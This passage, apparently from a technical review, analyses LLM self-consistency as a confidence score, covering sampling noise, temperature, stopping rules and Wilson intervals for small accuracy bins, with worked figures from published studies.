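|---|---|---|---|
| 19–1 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| 18–2 | 0.90 | 0.798 | 0.82 |
| 18–1–1 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 16–4 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| 10–10 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

A cut-off of 0.8 is therefore stricter for an entropy score than for a vote share. On a four-option question, 18 votes out of 20 just miss the entropy cut-off, while on a five-option question the same votes can pass it. In the radiology study, a vote-share cut-off of 0.8 would have let through at least as many of the potentially harmful errors as the entropy cut-off did. For ensembles of three models, however, the same study applies the 0.8 cut-off to the average of the members' vote shares instead of an entropy score.

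The chance of passing the cut-off also depends on the number of samples. Wind and colleagues drew 20 samples from most models, five from two of them and three from DeepSeek-R1, whose long reasoning means each sample takes a lot of computation. With three or five samples, only a unanimous answer can reach 0.8. If a model gives a particular answer to a four-option question with a probability of 0.8, that answer will pass the cut-off 51% of the time with three samples, 33% with five and 7% with 20. A model with fewer samples will therefore look more confident, and its wrong answers will more often count as dangerously overconfident. This hardly affects averages over 34 models, but it would distort a comparison between DeepSeek-R1 and a model with 20 samples.

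### Sampling noise and upward bias

The shop's bins, with five samples per text, are just as sensitive to chance. Suppose the model labels a message "complaint" with probability 0.8 and "other" with probability 0.2. All five samples will be "complaint" with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The votes will split 4–1 about 42% of the time and 3–2 about 26% of the time. If the shop repeated the procedure many times, the message would sometimes land in each of the three bins, and "other" would win the vote in about 6% of the repetitions.

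The usual measure of this noise is the standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. For the share of k samples that give a label with probability p, it is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ k)

Halving the standard error therefore takes four times as many samples. The table gives the standard error for the share of votes that go to the model's preferred label, followed by the average vote share in a two-label task:

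| Probability of preferred label | Standard error: 5 samples | 20 samples | 50 samples | Average vote share: 5 samples | 20 samples | 50 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The averages show that the vote share is too high when the model is undecided. If it is equally likely to give either label, five samples split 5–0 with a probability of 1/16, 4–1 with 5/16 and 3–2 with 10/16. The average vote share is then

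(1 × 1.0 + 5 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.6) ÷ 16 = 0.69

With two possible labels, the vote share is the fraction of samples that give the more common one, so chance can push it above 0.5 but never below. Over five samples, it averages 0.69 if the model picks each label with equal probability, and 0.70 if it picks one with probability 0.6. Five samples therefore barely distinguish a model that is guessing from one with a slight preference.

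*Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs* (Nowak, 2025) derives a limit on this bias for two labels. The bias arises because the less likely label sometimes wins the vote, and the vote share then counts its votes instead of the preferred label's. This happens most often when the two labels are equally likely. By bounding that worst case, Nowak proves that the bias is at most √(1/(2πn)) for an even number of samples n, which is about 0.09 for 20 samples and 0.06 for 50. When the preferred label has a probability of 0.95, the other label almost never wins, and the bias is negligible even with five samples.

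Measuring the fraction of pairs of runs that agree avoids the bias. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) uses this score after having models turn each written requirement into a logical formula five times. Five runs make ten pairs, so a 4–1 split gives six agreeing pairs, or 0.6, a 3–2 split gives 0.4, and a 3–1–1 split gives 0.3. When a model guesses between two labels, the score averages 0.5 at any number of samples, which is the true chance that two runs agree. With two labels, though, it ranks texts in the same order as the vote share, so it would not help the shop choose which messages to check.

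These calculations assume that the samples for a text are independent, with the same probabilities in every run. Separate calls with an identical prompt should come close to this. Cached responses and shared random seeds break the assumption. The clinical-trial system also breaks it, because the model corrects its earlier value in each round. Nowak suggests extending the analysis to correlated calls. If the votes of any two calls about the same text had a correlation of 0.1, 20 calls would measure the model's preference about as precisely as 7 independent ones.

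### How noise blurs the bins

Noise in the score also affects the accuracy of each bin. Suppose that the shop has 100 messages of two kinds. On 80 easy ones, the model gives its preferred label with a probability of 0.95, and that label is correct for 95% of them. On 20 hard ones, both figures are 0.6. The table shows what the shop could expect from four ways of separating them:

| Samples | Votes needed for the high bin | Easy messages in the lower bin | Hard messages in the lower bin | Accuracy, lower bin | Accuracy, high bin |
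|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | All 5 | 18 | 18 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| 5 | At least 4 | 2 | 12 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| 20 | All 20 | 51 | 20 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| 20 | At least 16 | 0 | 19 | 0.60 | 0.95 |

When all five samples must agree for a message to enter the upper bin, half the messages in the lower bin are easy ones on which one sample happened to disagree. They raise the lower bin's accuracy to 0.77 and make the score look much less informative than it is. With 20 samples and a cut-off at 0.8, the lower bin contains almost only hard messages, and its accuracy falls to 0.60. The accuracy gap between the bins doubles from 17 points to about 34, although the model and the messages are the same.

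Taking more samples does not help if the cut-off stays at unanimity, because unanimity is harder to reach with more samples. An easy message has a 77% chance of getting five identical votes but only a 36% chance of getting 20, so with 20 samples most easy messages fall into the lower bin.

These accuracies are for the label the model would give most often over many samples. On hard messages, the other label sometimes wins the vote. If the shop used the winning label as its prediction, accuracy in the lower bin would be about 0.74 in the first row and 0.56 in the last.

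Noise also lowers AUROC a little. If the shop knew the exact probabilities, ranking the 100 messages by them would give an AUROC of 0.77, while ranking them by the vote share of five samples gives 0.71.

### How much more samples help in practice

Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, measured the gain from extra samples on 17 sets of questions, most of them multiple-choice. They drew ten samples per question from three open reasoning models and repeatedly picked two, five or eight of the ten at random. They also asked the models to state their confidence, and they tested a combined score, the plain average of vote share and stated confidence. These are the average AUROC values:

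| Score | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities and other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share, 2 samples | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Vote share, 5 samples | 0.761 | 0.732 | 0.693 |
| Vote share, 8 samples | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Stated confidence, 1 sample | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, 8 samples | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Combined score, 2 samples | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |

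Going from two samples to five improved vote share as a confidence score by about six points, and going from five to eight added another two or three, so a test with very few samples underrates it. Even with eight samples, vote share did worse on average than stated confidence, though it did better on some subjects, such as law (0.668 against 0.594). A score combining the two signals with two samples beat either signal alone with eight, so someone who can make a second call would gain more by also asking for a confidence rating than by making six further calls.

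The benefit of extra samples also varied between models. On grade-school mathematics problems, increasing the number of samples from two to eight raised the AUROC from 0.658 to 0.759 for gpt-oss-20b, but only from 0.570 to 0.597 for Qwen3-30B. Qwen's answers probably agreed so often that extra samples revealed little disagreement.

Sampling noise can explain part of the poor result that Merdjanovska and colleagues got with four samples. For Qwen3-32B without reasoning, the AUROC of the label-token probability was only five points higher than that of the vote share, so a more precise vote share would probably still have performed worse than stated confidence. Noise explains even less of Ding's weak result for GPT-4.1 on GPQA, because with 50 samples per question the standard error of the vote share is at most 0.07.

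Finding the modal label takes fewer samples than measuring the vote share. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) classifies Llama 3.1 8B's responses to each prompt under 20 different settings, to see whether a safety verdict depends on chance. A single response had the same label as the majority of all 20 for 92.5% of prompts, and the majority of three matched it for 95%. Three samples may therefore be enough if only a stable label is needed. They usually find a text's most probable label whether its probability is 0.95 or 0.7, but telling those two cases apart takes far more than three samples.

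### Temperature changes the score

If the model chooses between two single-token labels and writes no reasoning first, the odds at temperature T are the odds at temperature 1 raised to the power 1/T. For example, a probability of 0.8 at temperature 1 means odds of 4 to 1. At temperature 0.5, the odds become 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94.

| Temperature | Probability of preferred label | Chance that five samples agree |
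|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 74% |
| 0.7 | 0.88 | 52% |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 33% |
| 1.5 | 0.72 | 19% |

Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.5 more than doubles the chance that this text lands in the high bin, but the model's most probable label for it is no more likely to be correct. No such simple formula applies when a model reasons before answering.

In a real classification task, small changes in temperature moved many texts across the cut-off. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* started with 2,530 texts and removed those for which either of two prompts failed to produce a label in four of five runs. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement between the runs, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance:

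| Model | Temperature | Fleiss' kappa, by prompt | Texts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.5 | 0.78 and 0.78 | 6% |
| GPT-4 | 0.7 | 0.71 and 0.73 | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.5 | 0.62 and 0.63 | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7 | 0.52 and 0.54 | 25% |

For GPT-4o, a rise of 0.2 in temperature increased the number of removed texts by more than half.

Agreement can also change while accuracy stays about the same. Tichý, Marklová and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation*, had three models classify 115 uses of the word "like" in conversation, at temperatures from 0 to 2. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave identical labels in every run at 0 and 0.5. By a temperature of 2, agreement between runs had fallen to a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (a similar measure for pairs of runs), while accuracy had dipped slightly and then stayed broadly stable. The other two models made formatting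 errors at high temperatures. At 1.5, GLM-5.1 failed to give a usable response in 28 of 345 cases, and every DeepSeek-V4 Pro response failed. A user who counts failed responses as votes will mistake formatting errors for uncertainty about the label.

A moderate temperature should work best for sorting. With two labels, temperature does not change which texts have the higher probabilities, so it would not affect AUROC with unlimited samples. With few samples, a low temperature hides differences between texts because the samples for most texts all agree, and a very high one splits the samples for every text almost evenly between the labels. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) reports this pattern for an entropy score used to check whether a model has called the right software function. Compared with a temperature of 1.0, AUROC was up to 0.09 lower at 0.5 and up to 0.04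 higher at 1.5, and the gain disappeared at higher temperatures. Using 30 samples instead of 10 added only 0.01 to 0.03, and 40 did no better than 30. At the best settings, the score did about as well as one based on the token probabilities of a single output.

Users can also choose the temperature to improve calibration. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) tests models that answer questions about another model's internal activity. It picks the temperature at which average agreement equals accuracy on a few labelled items. Five items were enough to bring the calibration error on the rest close to its minimum. The best temperature ranged from 1.0 for one model to 2.0 for another. These models gave open-ended answers, but with two labels, raising the temperature cannot bring the winning label's average vote share below 0.5. It also cannot correct a model that is confidently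 wrong on some texts and right on others.

### The Gemma study's AUROC of 0.999

Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, drew ten responses per trivia question from Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, at a temperature of 0.7, and reported an AUROC of 0.999 for "self-consistency". This result seems to show that ten samples can make the score almost perfect.

The score in that test is the number of correct responses out of ten, not a vote share. Cacioli explains the 0.999 by noting that questions with ten correct responses are almost always answered correctly on any given attempt, and questions with none almost never are. The test therefore uses the answer key both to compute the score and to evaluate it.

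The AUROC for the shop's ten texts rises from 0.64 to 1 when they are ranked by sample accuracy instead of vote share. This happens because, in a two-label task, the majority label is correct exactly when more than half the samples are correct. The sarcastic complaint has a vote share of 1.0 and a sample accuracy of 0, so vote share ranks it among the best predictions and sample accuracy ranks it last. Ranking by sample accuracy would give an AUROC of 1 on any two-label task without tied votes, however poor the model.

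The figure shows that Gemma was usually either right every time or wrong every time. On a separate set of 2,000 questions, 48.2% had ten correct responses and 36.5% had none. The figure does not show whether the wrong responses to a question agreed with each other, which determines how well a vote share would work.

Cacioli used the counts mainly to train the model to state its confidence. This use is legitimate because only the training requires an answer key. The planned version failed because it left out every question with a wrong modal answer, so the model learned to report high confidence on everything. In a second attempt that included those questions, stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.774 on new trivia questions, up from 0.554, using one response per question. But the model's accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.7%, and Cacioli describes the result as exploratory.

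### Dividing a budget and deciding when to stop

A fixed number of calls can go towards more texts or more samples per text. Nowak finds the best split for estimating a model's average self-consistency over a two-label task. With m texts and n samples of each, the expected squared error is at most

1/(8m) + 1/(πn) + 1/(2mn)

The terms come from looking at only some of the texts, from the upward bias of the vote share, and from noise in the individual scores. For a total of B calls, the limit is lowest at

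m = √(πB ÷ 8) and n = √(8B ÷ π)

With 7,000 calls, that means about 52 texts with 134 samples each. Pangakis and colleagues spent a similar number of calls on each annotation task, but they took about seven samples of roughly 1,000 texts. This was better for their purpose, because they wanted to know whether unanimous labels were more accurate than split ones. With only 52 texts, very few would have been in the split group, however many times each text was sampled. The formula also assumes the worst case, a model that is undecided on every text. A model that mostly repeats its answers has little bias to remove and needs far fewer samples per text.

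The number of samples can also vary from text to text. A user might keep sampling until one label is clearly ahead, but checking after every vote makes it more likely that sampling stops when the wrong label is ahead by chance. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase et al., 2026) presents a stopping rule that allows for this. The user chooses a label and an error level in advance, and the rule limits the probability of ever wrongly certifying that label as the model's most likely answer to that level, whenever the user decides to stop.

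The rule works like a series of bets. The user starts with a stake of 1 and picks a fraction λ. Each vote for the chosen label multiplies the stake by 1 + λ, and each vote for its rival multiplies it by 1 − λ. If the chosen label is no more likely than the rival, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. With two labels and λ = 0.5, eight votes in a row for the chosen label are enough to pass 20, since 1.5⁸ is about 26. If the rival gets one vote, the chosen label needs ten in total. The Beta-distribution rule described earlier stops sooner but does not give this guarantee. The full version of CITE also tries many values of λ at once and allows for answers that have not yet appeared, which matters for open-ended questions but not for a fixed list of labels.

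The expected number of samples grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the top two labels. In the earlier example, the gap is 0.9 for an easy message and 0.2 for a hard one, so the hard message needs roughly 20 times as many samples. Because the rule stops when one label is well ahead, the vote share at the stopping point tends to be too high and is unsuitable for bins designed for a fixed number of samples.

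Ota and colleagues point out that the guarantee does not cover whether the answer is correct. The rule needs the fewest samples on texts where the model never changes its answer, including the sarcastic complaint.

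## What accuracy in a bin with few items can show

Drawing more samples per text puts more texts in the right bin, but measuring a bin's accuracy requires gold labels, and the lower bins usually contain few labelled texts. Several published accuracies for low-agreement answers are based on fewer than 20 questions, and one is based on a single question.

### Why the lower bins are small

In the annotation tasks of Pangakis and colleagues, labels were unanimous on 85% of texts. At that rate, a researcher who hand-labels 100 texts at random will get only about 15 with split votes. With seven samples and two labels, a split can be 6–1, 5–2 or 4–3, which leaves about five texts per level on average.

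Better models can leave fewer items in the low-confidence bins because their repeated answers disagree less often. GPT-5's answers disagreed on only about 75 of 1,037 law-school admission questions. A random sample of labelled items falls into the bins in roughly the same proportions as the whole collection, so the uncertain items, which matter most for deciding what to review, get the fewest labels.

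### The Wilson interval

The labelled texts in a bin are a sample of all the texts that could fall there, so the accuracy measured on them is an estimate. A 95% confidence interval gives a range around it, calculated so that about 95% of such ranges would contain the true accuracy if someone repeated the sampling many times. The textbook version, for an observed accuracy p on n items, is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

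It fails in small bins. If one of four answers is right, it runs from −17% to 67%. If 20 of 20 are right, it has no width at all, as though 20 items had proved that the bin contains no errors. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval for this reason:

centre = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z ÷ (1 + z²/n) × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. Suppose that 5 of 13 answers are right. Then p is 0.385 and z²/n is 3.84 ÷ 13, or 0.296, which gives

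centre = (0.385 + 0.148) ÷ 1.296 = 0.411

half-width = 1.96 ÷ 1.296 × √(0.0182 + 0.0057) = 0.234

The interval runs from 18% to 64%, and its centre is slightly closer to 50% than the observed 38%. Anglin (2026) explains in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* that the formula in effect adds about four imaginary items, half of them right and half wrong. These added items matter a great deal in a bin of four and hardly at all in a bin of 400.

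Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several intervals on simulated evaluations of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, where they knew the true accuracy. Wilson intervals contained the true accuracy about as often as they should, and so did Bayesian intervals that start by treating every accuracy as equally likely. The textbook 95% interval contained it too rarely, only 92.5% of the time even with 100 questions. In Anglin's simulations, that rate sometimes fell to 60% or below when there were fewer than 50 items and accuracy was high.

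### The Korean medicine examination

Jang, Yun and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 can pass the Korean National Licensing Examination for Korean Medicine Doctors*, gave GPT-4 340 questions with five options each. They asked every question seven times in separate sessions and took the most frequent answer. They then sorted the questions by how many of the seven answers matched, and reported the share of questions and the accuracy at each level. Only certain whole numbers fit those percentages:

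| Matching answers | Share of questions | Questions | Reported accuracy | Correct samples | Highest accuracy possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 7 | 0.29% | 1 | 28.57% | 2 of 7 | 29% |
| 3 of 7 | 5.29% | 18 | 23.02% | 29 of 126 | 43% |
| 4 of 7 | 13.82% | 47 | 32.52% | 107 of 329 | 57% |
| 5 of 7 | 14.71% | 50 | 43.43% | 152 of 350 | 71% |
| 6 of 7 | 15.88% | 54 | 52.65% | 199 of 378 | 86% |
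| 7 of 7 | 50.00% | 170 | 86.47% | 1,029 of 1,190 | 100% |

The lowest confidence level contains only one question. Two of GPT-4's seven answers to it were right, an accuracy of 28.57%. Accuracy is lower at the next level, but that reversal depends on a single question, so it isn't evidence that accuracy falls as confidence rises.

The 28.57% also shows that the reported figures are sample accuracies, the share of sampled answers that are correct. The accuracy of a single majority answer could only be 0% or 100%. Part of the rise in sample accuracy with agreement is automatic. If four of seven answers match, at most four can be right, so sample accuracy at that level cannot exceed 57% even if every majority answer is correct.

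For questions with six matching answers, the majority accuracy can be estimated from the number of correct samples. Each question with a correct majority contributes six correct samples, and each of the others contributes at most one. A total of 199 correct samples therefore means that 29 to 33 of the 54 questions, or 54% to 61%, had correct majorities. The same reasoning for five matching answers gives 18 to 30 of 50 questions, or 36% to 60%. Because these ranges overlap, the published figures are not enough to determine whether six matching answers are a better sign than five.

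They do support a simpler comparison. The majority answers were right on 66.18% of all questions, which is 225 of 340. The unanimous answers account for 147 of these, so the other 78 came from questions with split votes:

| Vote | Questions | Majority correct | Accuracy | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 170 | 147 | 86% | 81% to 91% |
| Split | 170 | 78 | 46% | 39% to 53% |

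The 40-point gap is strong evidence that agreement predicted accuracy on this exam, because it is far too large to be chance in groups of this size. Some of the gap may reflect differences between subjects, since GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 40% on health law to 87.5% on herbology, and Jang and colleagues do not report agreement within each subject.

### Low-agreement groups of four and thirteen

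*Performance of Large Language Models on a Neurology Board–Style Examination* (Schubert, Wick and Venkataramani, 2023) has much smaller low-agreement groups. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each of 100 multiple-choice questions 50 times, and called an answer highly reproducible if a model gave it in more than 75% of the runs.

| Model | Reproducibility | Correct | Accuracy | 95% Wilson interval |
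|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | High | 78 of 96 | 81% | 72% to 88% |
| GPT-4 | Low | 1 of 4 | 25% | 5% to 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | High | 66 of 88 | 75% | 65% to 83% |
| GPT-3.5 | Low | 5 of 13 | 38% | 18% to 64% |

(The GPT-3.5 groups add up to 101 questions instead of 100, so at least one of the counts is slightly off.)

Fifty runs per question give a good estimate of each vote share, but GPT-4's low group contains only four questions, too few to tell whether answers in that group are mostly wrong or mostly right. Its true accuracy could be 10% or 65%.

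Schubert and colleagues report that the difference between high and low groups is statistically significant for both GPT-4 (p = 0.04) and GPT-3.5 (p = 0.02). Newcombe's standard method for combining two Wilson intervals gives a gap of between 10 and 78 points for GPT-4 and between 9 and 59 points for GPT-3.5. The direction of the difference is probably real, especially as it matches the Korean results, but its size is almost unknown. GPT-4's result is also fragile, because an exact test would give a p-value of about 0.18 if one more of the four answers had been right.

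Because the low-reproducibility group is small, the score also helps a reviewer find few of the errors. GPT-4 got 21 of the 100 questions wrong, and 18 of those errors were in the highly reproducible group, so a reviewer who checked every low-reproducibility answer would find only the other three.

In this study, the lower bins are even emptier for stated confidence. The models rated their confidence from 1 to 5 on the full set of 1,956 questions. GPT-4 gave a 4 or 5 to 292 of its 294 wrong answers, and GPT-3.5 gave a 4 or 5 to all 650 of its wrong answers.

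### Llama's apparent inversion

A small bin can also create a striking result against the self-consistency score. On the GPQA science questions, Bahuguna found that Llama-3-8B's high-agreement answers were its least accurate. The Wilson intervals show how little separates the three bins:

| Vote share | Correct | Accuracy | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to below 0.50 | 24 of 79 | 30% | 21% to 41% |
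| 0.50 to below 0.75 | 28 of 84 | 33% | 24% to 44% |
| 0.75 to 1.00 | 10 of 35 | 29% | 16% to 45% |

The high-confidence bin is two points less accurate than the low-confidence bin, but the interval for that difference runs from 18 points worse to 17 points better. The data are compatible with accuracy falling as confidence rises, with no relation between the two, and with a useful rise in accuracy.

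Accuracy in the high bin also differed greatly between the two parts of the study. Bahuguna used 47 exploratory questions to form hypotheses and 151 to test them. Llama's high-agreement answers were right on 3 of 21 questions (14%) in the test set and, by subtraction from the totals, 7 of 14 (50%) in the exploratory set. The exploratory questions were easier, which may explain part of the difference, but accuracy in a bin this small can also vary widely by chance.

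Bahuguna calls the failure of agreement on these questions the paper's largest open problem, and objects that general overconfidence does not explain why Llama's top bin is less accurate than its bottom one. That difference may be due to chance. The top bin's accuracy is still clearly low, since even the upper end of its interval is only 45%.

A few dozen items can be enough to support a modest claim, such as an upper limit on accuracy. Before looking at the test set, Bahuguna predicted that accuracy in the top bin would be no higher than 70% for either model. In that bin, Llama answered 3 of 21 items correctly and Qwen2.5-7B answered 22 of 43. The upper limits of the Wilson intervals are 35% and 65%, so both results rule out an accuracy above 70%.

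Qwen was also more accurate when its samples agreed most. It answered 31 of 59 questions correctly in the top bin and 42 of 139 in the other two combined, a gap of 22 points with an interval of 7 to 36. Merging the lower bins after seeing the results makes this comparison a little too favourable, but accuracy in the top bin is also higher than in each lower bin separately.

### More samples do not add items

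The Korean exam's unanimous group contains 1,190 answers but only 170 independent results, because the seven identical answers to each question are either all correct or all incorrect. The correct interval is therefore 81% to 91%. Treating all 1,190 answers as independent would narrow it to 84% to 88%.

Survey statisticians have a formula for data that come in groups like this. Anglin applies it to several texts by the same person, and it works equally well for several samples of the same item. If each of N items has k samples, and ρ is the correlation between the correctness of two samples of one item, then

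effective sample size = N × k ÷ (1 + ρ(k − 1))

With unanimous votes, ρ is 1 and the effective sample size is N. With 100 items and a ρ of 0.8, increasing the samples per item from five to 50 raises the effective sample size only from 119 to 124 independent answers. This formula applies to sample accuracy. For majority correctness, each item yields one result regardless of how many samples it has.

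A bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new datasets from the original one, should therefore redraw whole items and keep each item's samples together. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026) uses 30 answers from Claude Haiku 4.5 to each of 300 school mathematics problems and 150 competition problems. It redraws whole problems 2,000 times to measure the uncertainty in its estimate of ρ.

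Items may also come in groups. Suppose the shop labels 300 messages, 30 from each of ten customers, and the model is more accurate on some customers' messages than on others'. If the correlation between messages from the same customer is 0.1, the number of messages has to be divided by 1 + 0.1 × 29, or 3.9, so the 300 messages give only as much information as about 77 independent ones. Anglin found that a Wilson interval based on the effective sample size, with a further correction for the small number of people, contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues had earlier found no ready-made interval of this type and recommended a Bayesian model of the groups, which also worked well but takes more effort to set up.

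### Bins without errors and weighted averages

A bin with no observed errors can still have a substantial true error rate. If the true rate were 14%, the chance of finding no errors in 20 items would be 0.86²⁰, or about 5%. A bin of 20 items with no errors therefore rules out only error rates above about 14%, at 95% confidence. The two-sided Wilson interval is slightly wider and ends at 16%.

If the reviewer notices every error, ruling out a 5% error rate at 95% confidence takes 59 items with no errors, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026) makes this calculation for people checking AI test records for flaws. If reviewers catch only 80% of the flaws, they need about 75 records with no flaws found, and if an automated checker catches half, it needs about 120. Similarly, a tired coder labelling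 answers who tends to accept the model's answer will make a bin look more accurate than it is.

Expected calibration error can conceal a bad small bin because it weights every bin by its support. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 texts are in a high bin with an average score of 0.99 and an accuracy of 0.97, and 50 are in a low bin with an average score of 0.60 and an accuracy of 0.20:

ECE = 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.039

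An ECE below 0.04 looks respectable, even though the score is 40 points too high in the low bin. If half the texts in that bin were right instead of a fifth, ECE would fall only to 0.024.

Maximum calibration error avoids the weighting by reporting only the gap in the worst bin, but it is very sensitive to chance. Suppose a bin contains four items with a score of 0.6, and their true accuracy is also 0.6. The observed accuracy would still differ from the score by 21 points on average, because four items can only have an observed accuracy of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%.

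For Qwen3-4B, *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) reports an expected calibration error of 44.5 ± 0.5 points and a maximum calibration error of 84 ± 18 points, using a score that counts how many different answers the samples contain. The maximum would be this unstable if the worst bin were nearly empty, but the published figures do not include the number of items per bin. Listing the number of items and the Wilson interval for every bin is more informative than either summary.

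### How many labels a bin needs

Rearranging the textbook formula gives the number of labelled items needed for an interval of plus or minus h:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ h²

Estimating an accuracy of 90% with a margin of five points requires about 138 labeled items from the bin (3.84 × 0.09 ÷ 0.0025). If the bin contains 5% of the collection, a user who picks texts at random will need to label about 2,800 to get 138 from it.

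Anglin gives similar figures for an interval that behaves better than the textbook one, a simplified form of Wilson's. The last column below adds the number of random texts required for a bin that contains 5% of them:

| Expected accuracy | Labels for ±10 points | Labels for ±5 points | Labels for ±2.5 points | Random texts for ±5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78 | 320 | 1,288 | 6,400 |
| 80% | 61 | 245 | 983 | 4,900 |
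| 90% | 40 | 145 | 562 | 2,900 |
| 95% | 31 | 93 | 314 | 1,860 |

Low-confidence bins need the most labels for a given margin of error because their accuracy is usually closer to 50%, where chance affects the measured accuracy most. A bin with an expected accuracy of 70% needs more than twice as many labels as one at 90%. Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many labels.

Showing that one bin is more accurate than another can take far fewer items than measuring either bin's accuracy precisely. If unanimous labels are 88% accurate and split ones 69%, as estimated for GPT-4 on the annotation tasks, about 70 labelled texts in each group would give an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. By that standard, the 170 split votes on the Korean exam are more than enough, but GPT-4's four low-reproducibility neurology questions are far too few.

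### Merging, smoothing and labelling by bin

The easiest remedy is to merge small bins, as with the split votes on the Korean exam, but merging loses detail. If the shop merges its 4–1 and 3–2 votes, it can no longer tell whether the 4–1 labels are accurate enough to accept without review.

The user should also choose the bins before seeing the accuracies, because anyone who tries many boundaries and keeps the ones with the largest gap will find a gap even in random data. Guan, Dong and colleagues (2026) correct for a similar choice in *VERDICT*. Their system reads drawings of molecules with four different recognition models, instead of sampling one model repeatedly, and accepts a reading when enough of them agree. They chose their cut-offs on the same 263 images they used to report accuracy. When at least three of the four models agreed, 135 of 137 readings were right, and the lower limit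 of the Wilson interval was 94.8%. After a correction for having considered several cut-offs, the guaranteed minimum was 94.0%. The correction lowered the limit by less than a point because there were only four possible cut-offs.

Shrinkage keeps the bins separate but pulls each accuracy towards the overall one, with the strongest pull on the smallest bins:

adjusted accuracy = (correct + m × overall accuracy) ÷ (n + m)

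The user chooses m, which has the same effect as adding m items of average accuracy to each group. GPT-4 was right on 79 of the 100 neurology questions. With m set to 10, the estimate for its low group rises from 25% to (1 + 7.9) ÷ 14, or 64%, while the high group stays at 81%. Shrinkage prevents four questions from producing an extreme estimate, but the 64% comes mostly from the other 96 questions. If the low group's true accuracy is near 25%, the new estimate is far too high.

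Bowyer and colleagues avoid strong prior assumptions because these can narrow an interval but may bias the result if they are wrong. Their Bayesian interval assumes only that every accuracy is equally likely beforehand. For one correct answer out of four, it runs from 5% to 72%, almost the same as Wilson's interval. Shrinking a bin's estimated accuracy towards the overall rate is reasonable for predicting how many errors the bin will contain. But it should not be part of a test of whether the low bin is worse, because it assumes in advance that the bins are similar.

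Isotonic regression has a similar drawback. For Llama's three bins, it leaves the low bin at 30% and combines the other two at 38 of 119, or 32%. This removes an inversion that was probably noise, but it would also remove a real one, so a user who wants to know whether accuracy rises with agreement has to look at the original bins first.

Unlike these three methods, labelling the same number of texts from each bin adds information about the small bins. The user first scores the whole collection, then has people label a sample from each bin. For a bin with 5% of the texts and an expected accuracy of 90%, this takes 138 human labels instead of 2,800. The model still has to label about 2,800 texts to find those 138, which takes 14,000 calls at five samples each, but a user who is scoring a large collection anyway needs no extra calls.

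Guan and colleagues used this design to check molecule labels extracted from published papers. A chemist who did not know how many models had agreed judged 100 labels from each of two agreement levels, then another 100 from each:

| Models in agreement | Correct | Could not be judged | Accuracy | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of four | 198 of 199 | 1 | 99.5% | 97.2% to 99.9% |
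| Two of four | 183 of 191 | 9 | 95.8% | 92.0% to 97.9% |

Both intervals are narrow enough to act on. The lower level's accuracy depends somewhat on the nine labels the chemist could not judge, and would be 91.5% if all nine were wrong.

In an earlier test in the same project, Guan and colleagues gave GPT-4o 15 images that the four models could not agree on. It read one correctly (7%, interval 1% to 30%). They concluded that the result was inconclusive and repeated the test with a newer model, GPT-5.5, on 48 images. It read 20 correctly (42%, interval 29% to 56%). They also ran GPT-5.5 three times on each image but still counted the sample as 48 images, not 144 responses.

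When the same number of texts is labelled in each bin, the labelled texts no longer represent the collection, so the user must weight each bin's accuracy by its share of the collection to get the overall accuracy. Suppose the high bin contains 95% of the texts, and 97 of 100 labelled texts in it are right, compared with 60 of 100 in the low bin. The overall accuracy is 0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.60, or 95%. Pooling the labelled texts without weighting would give 157 of 200, or 79%.

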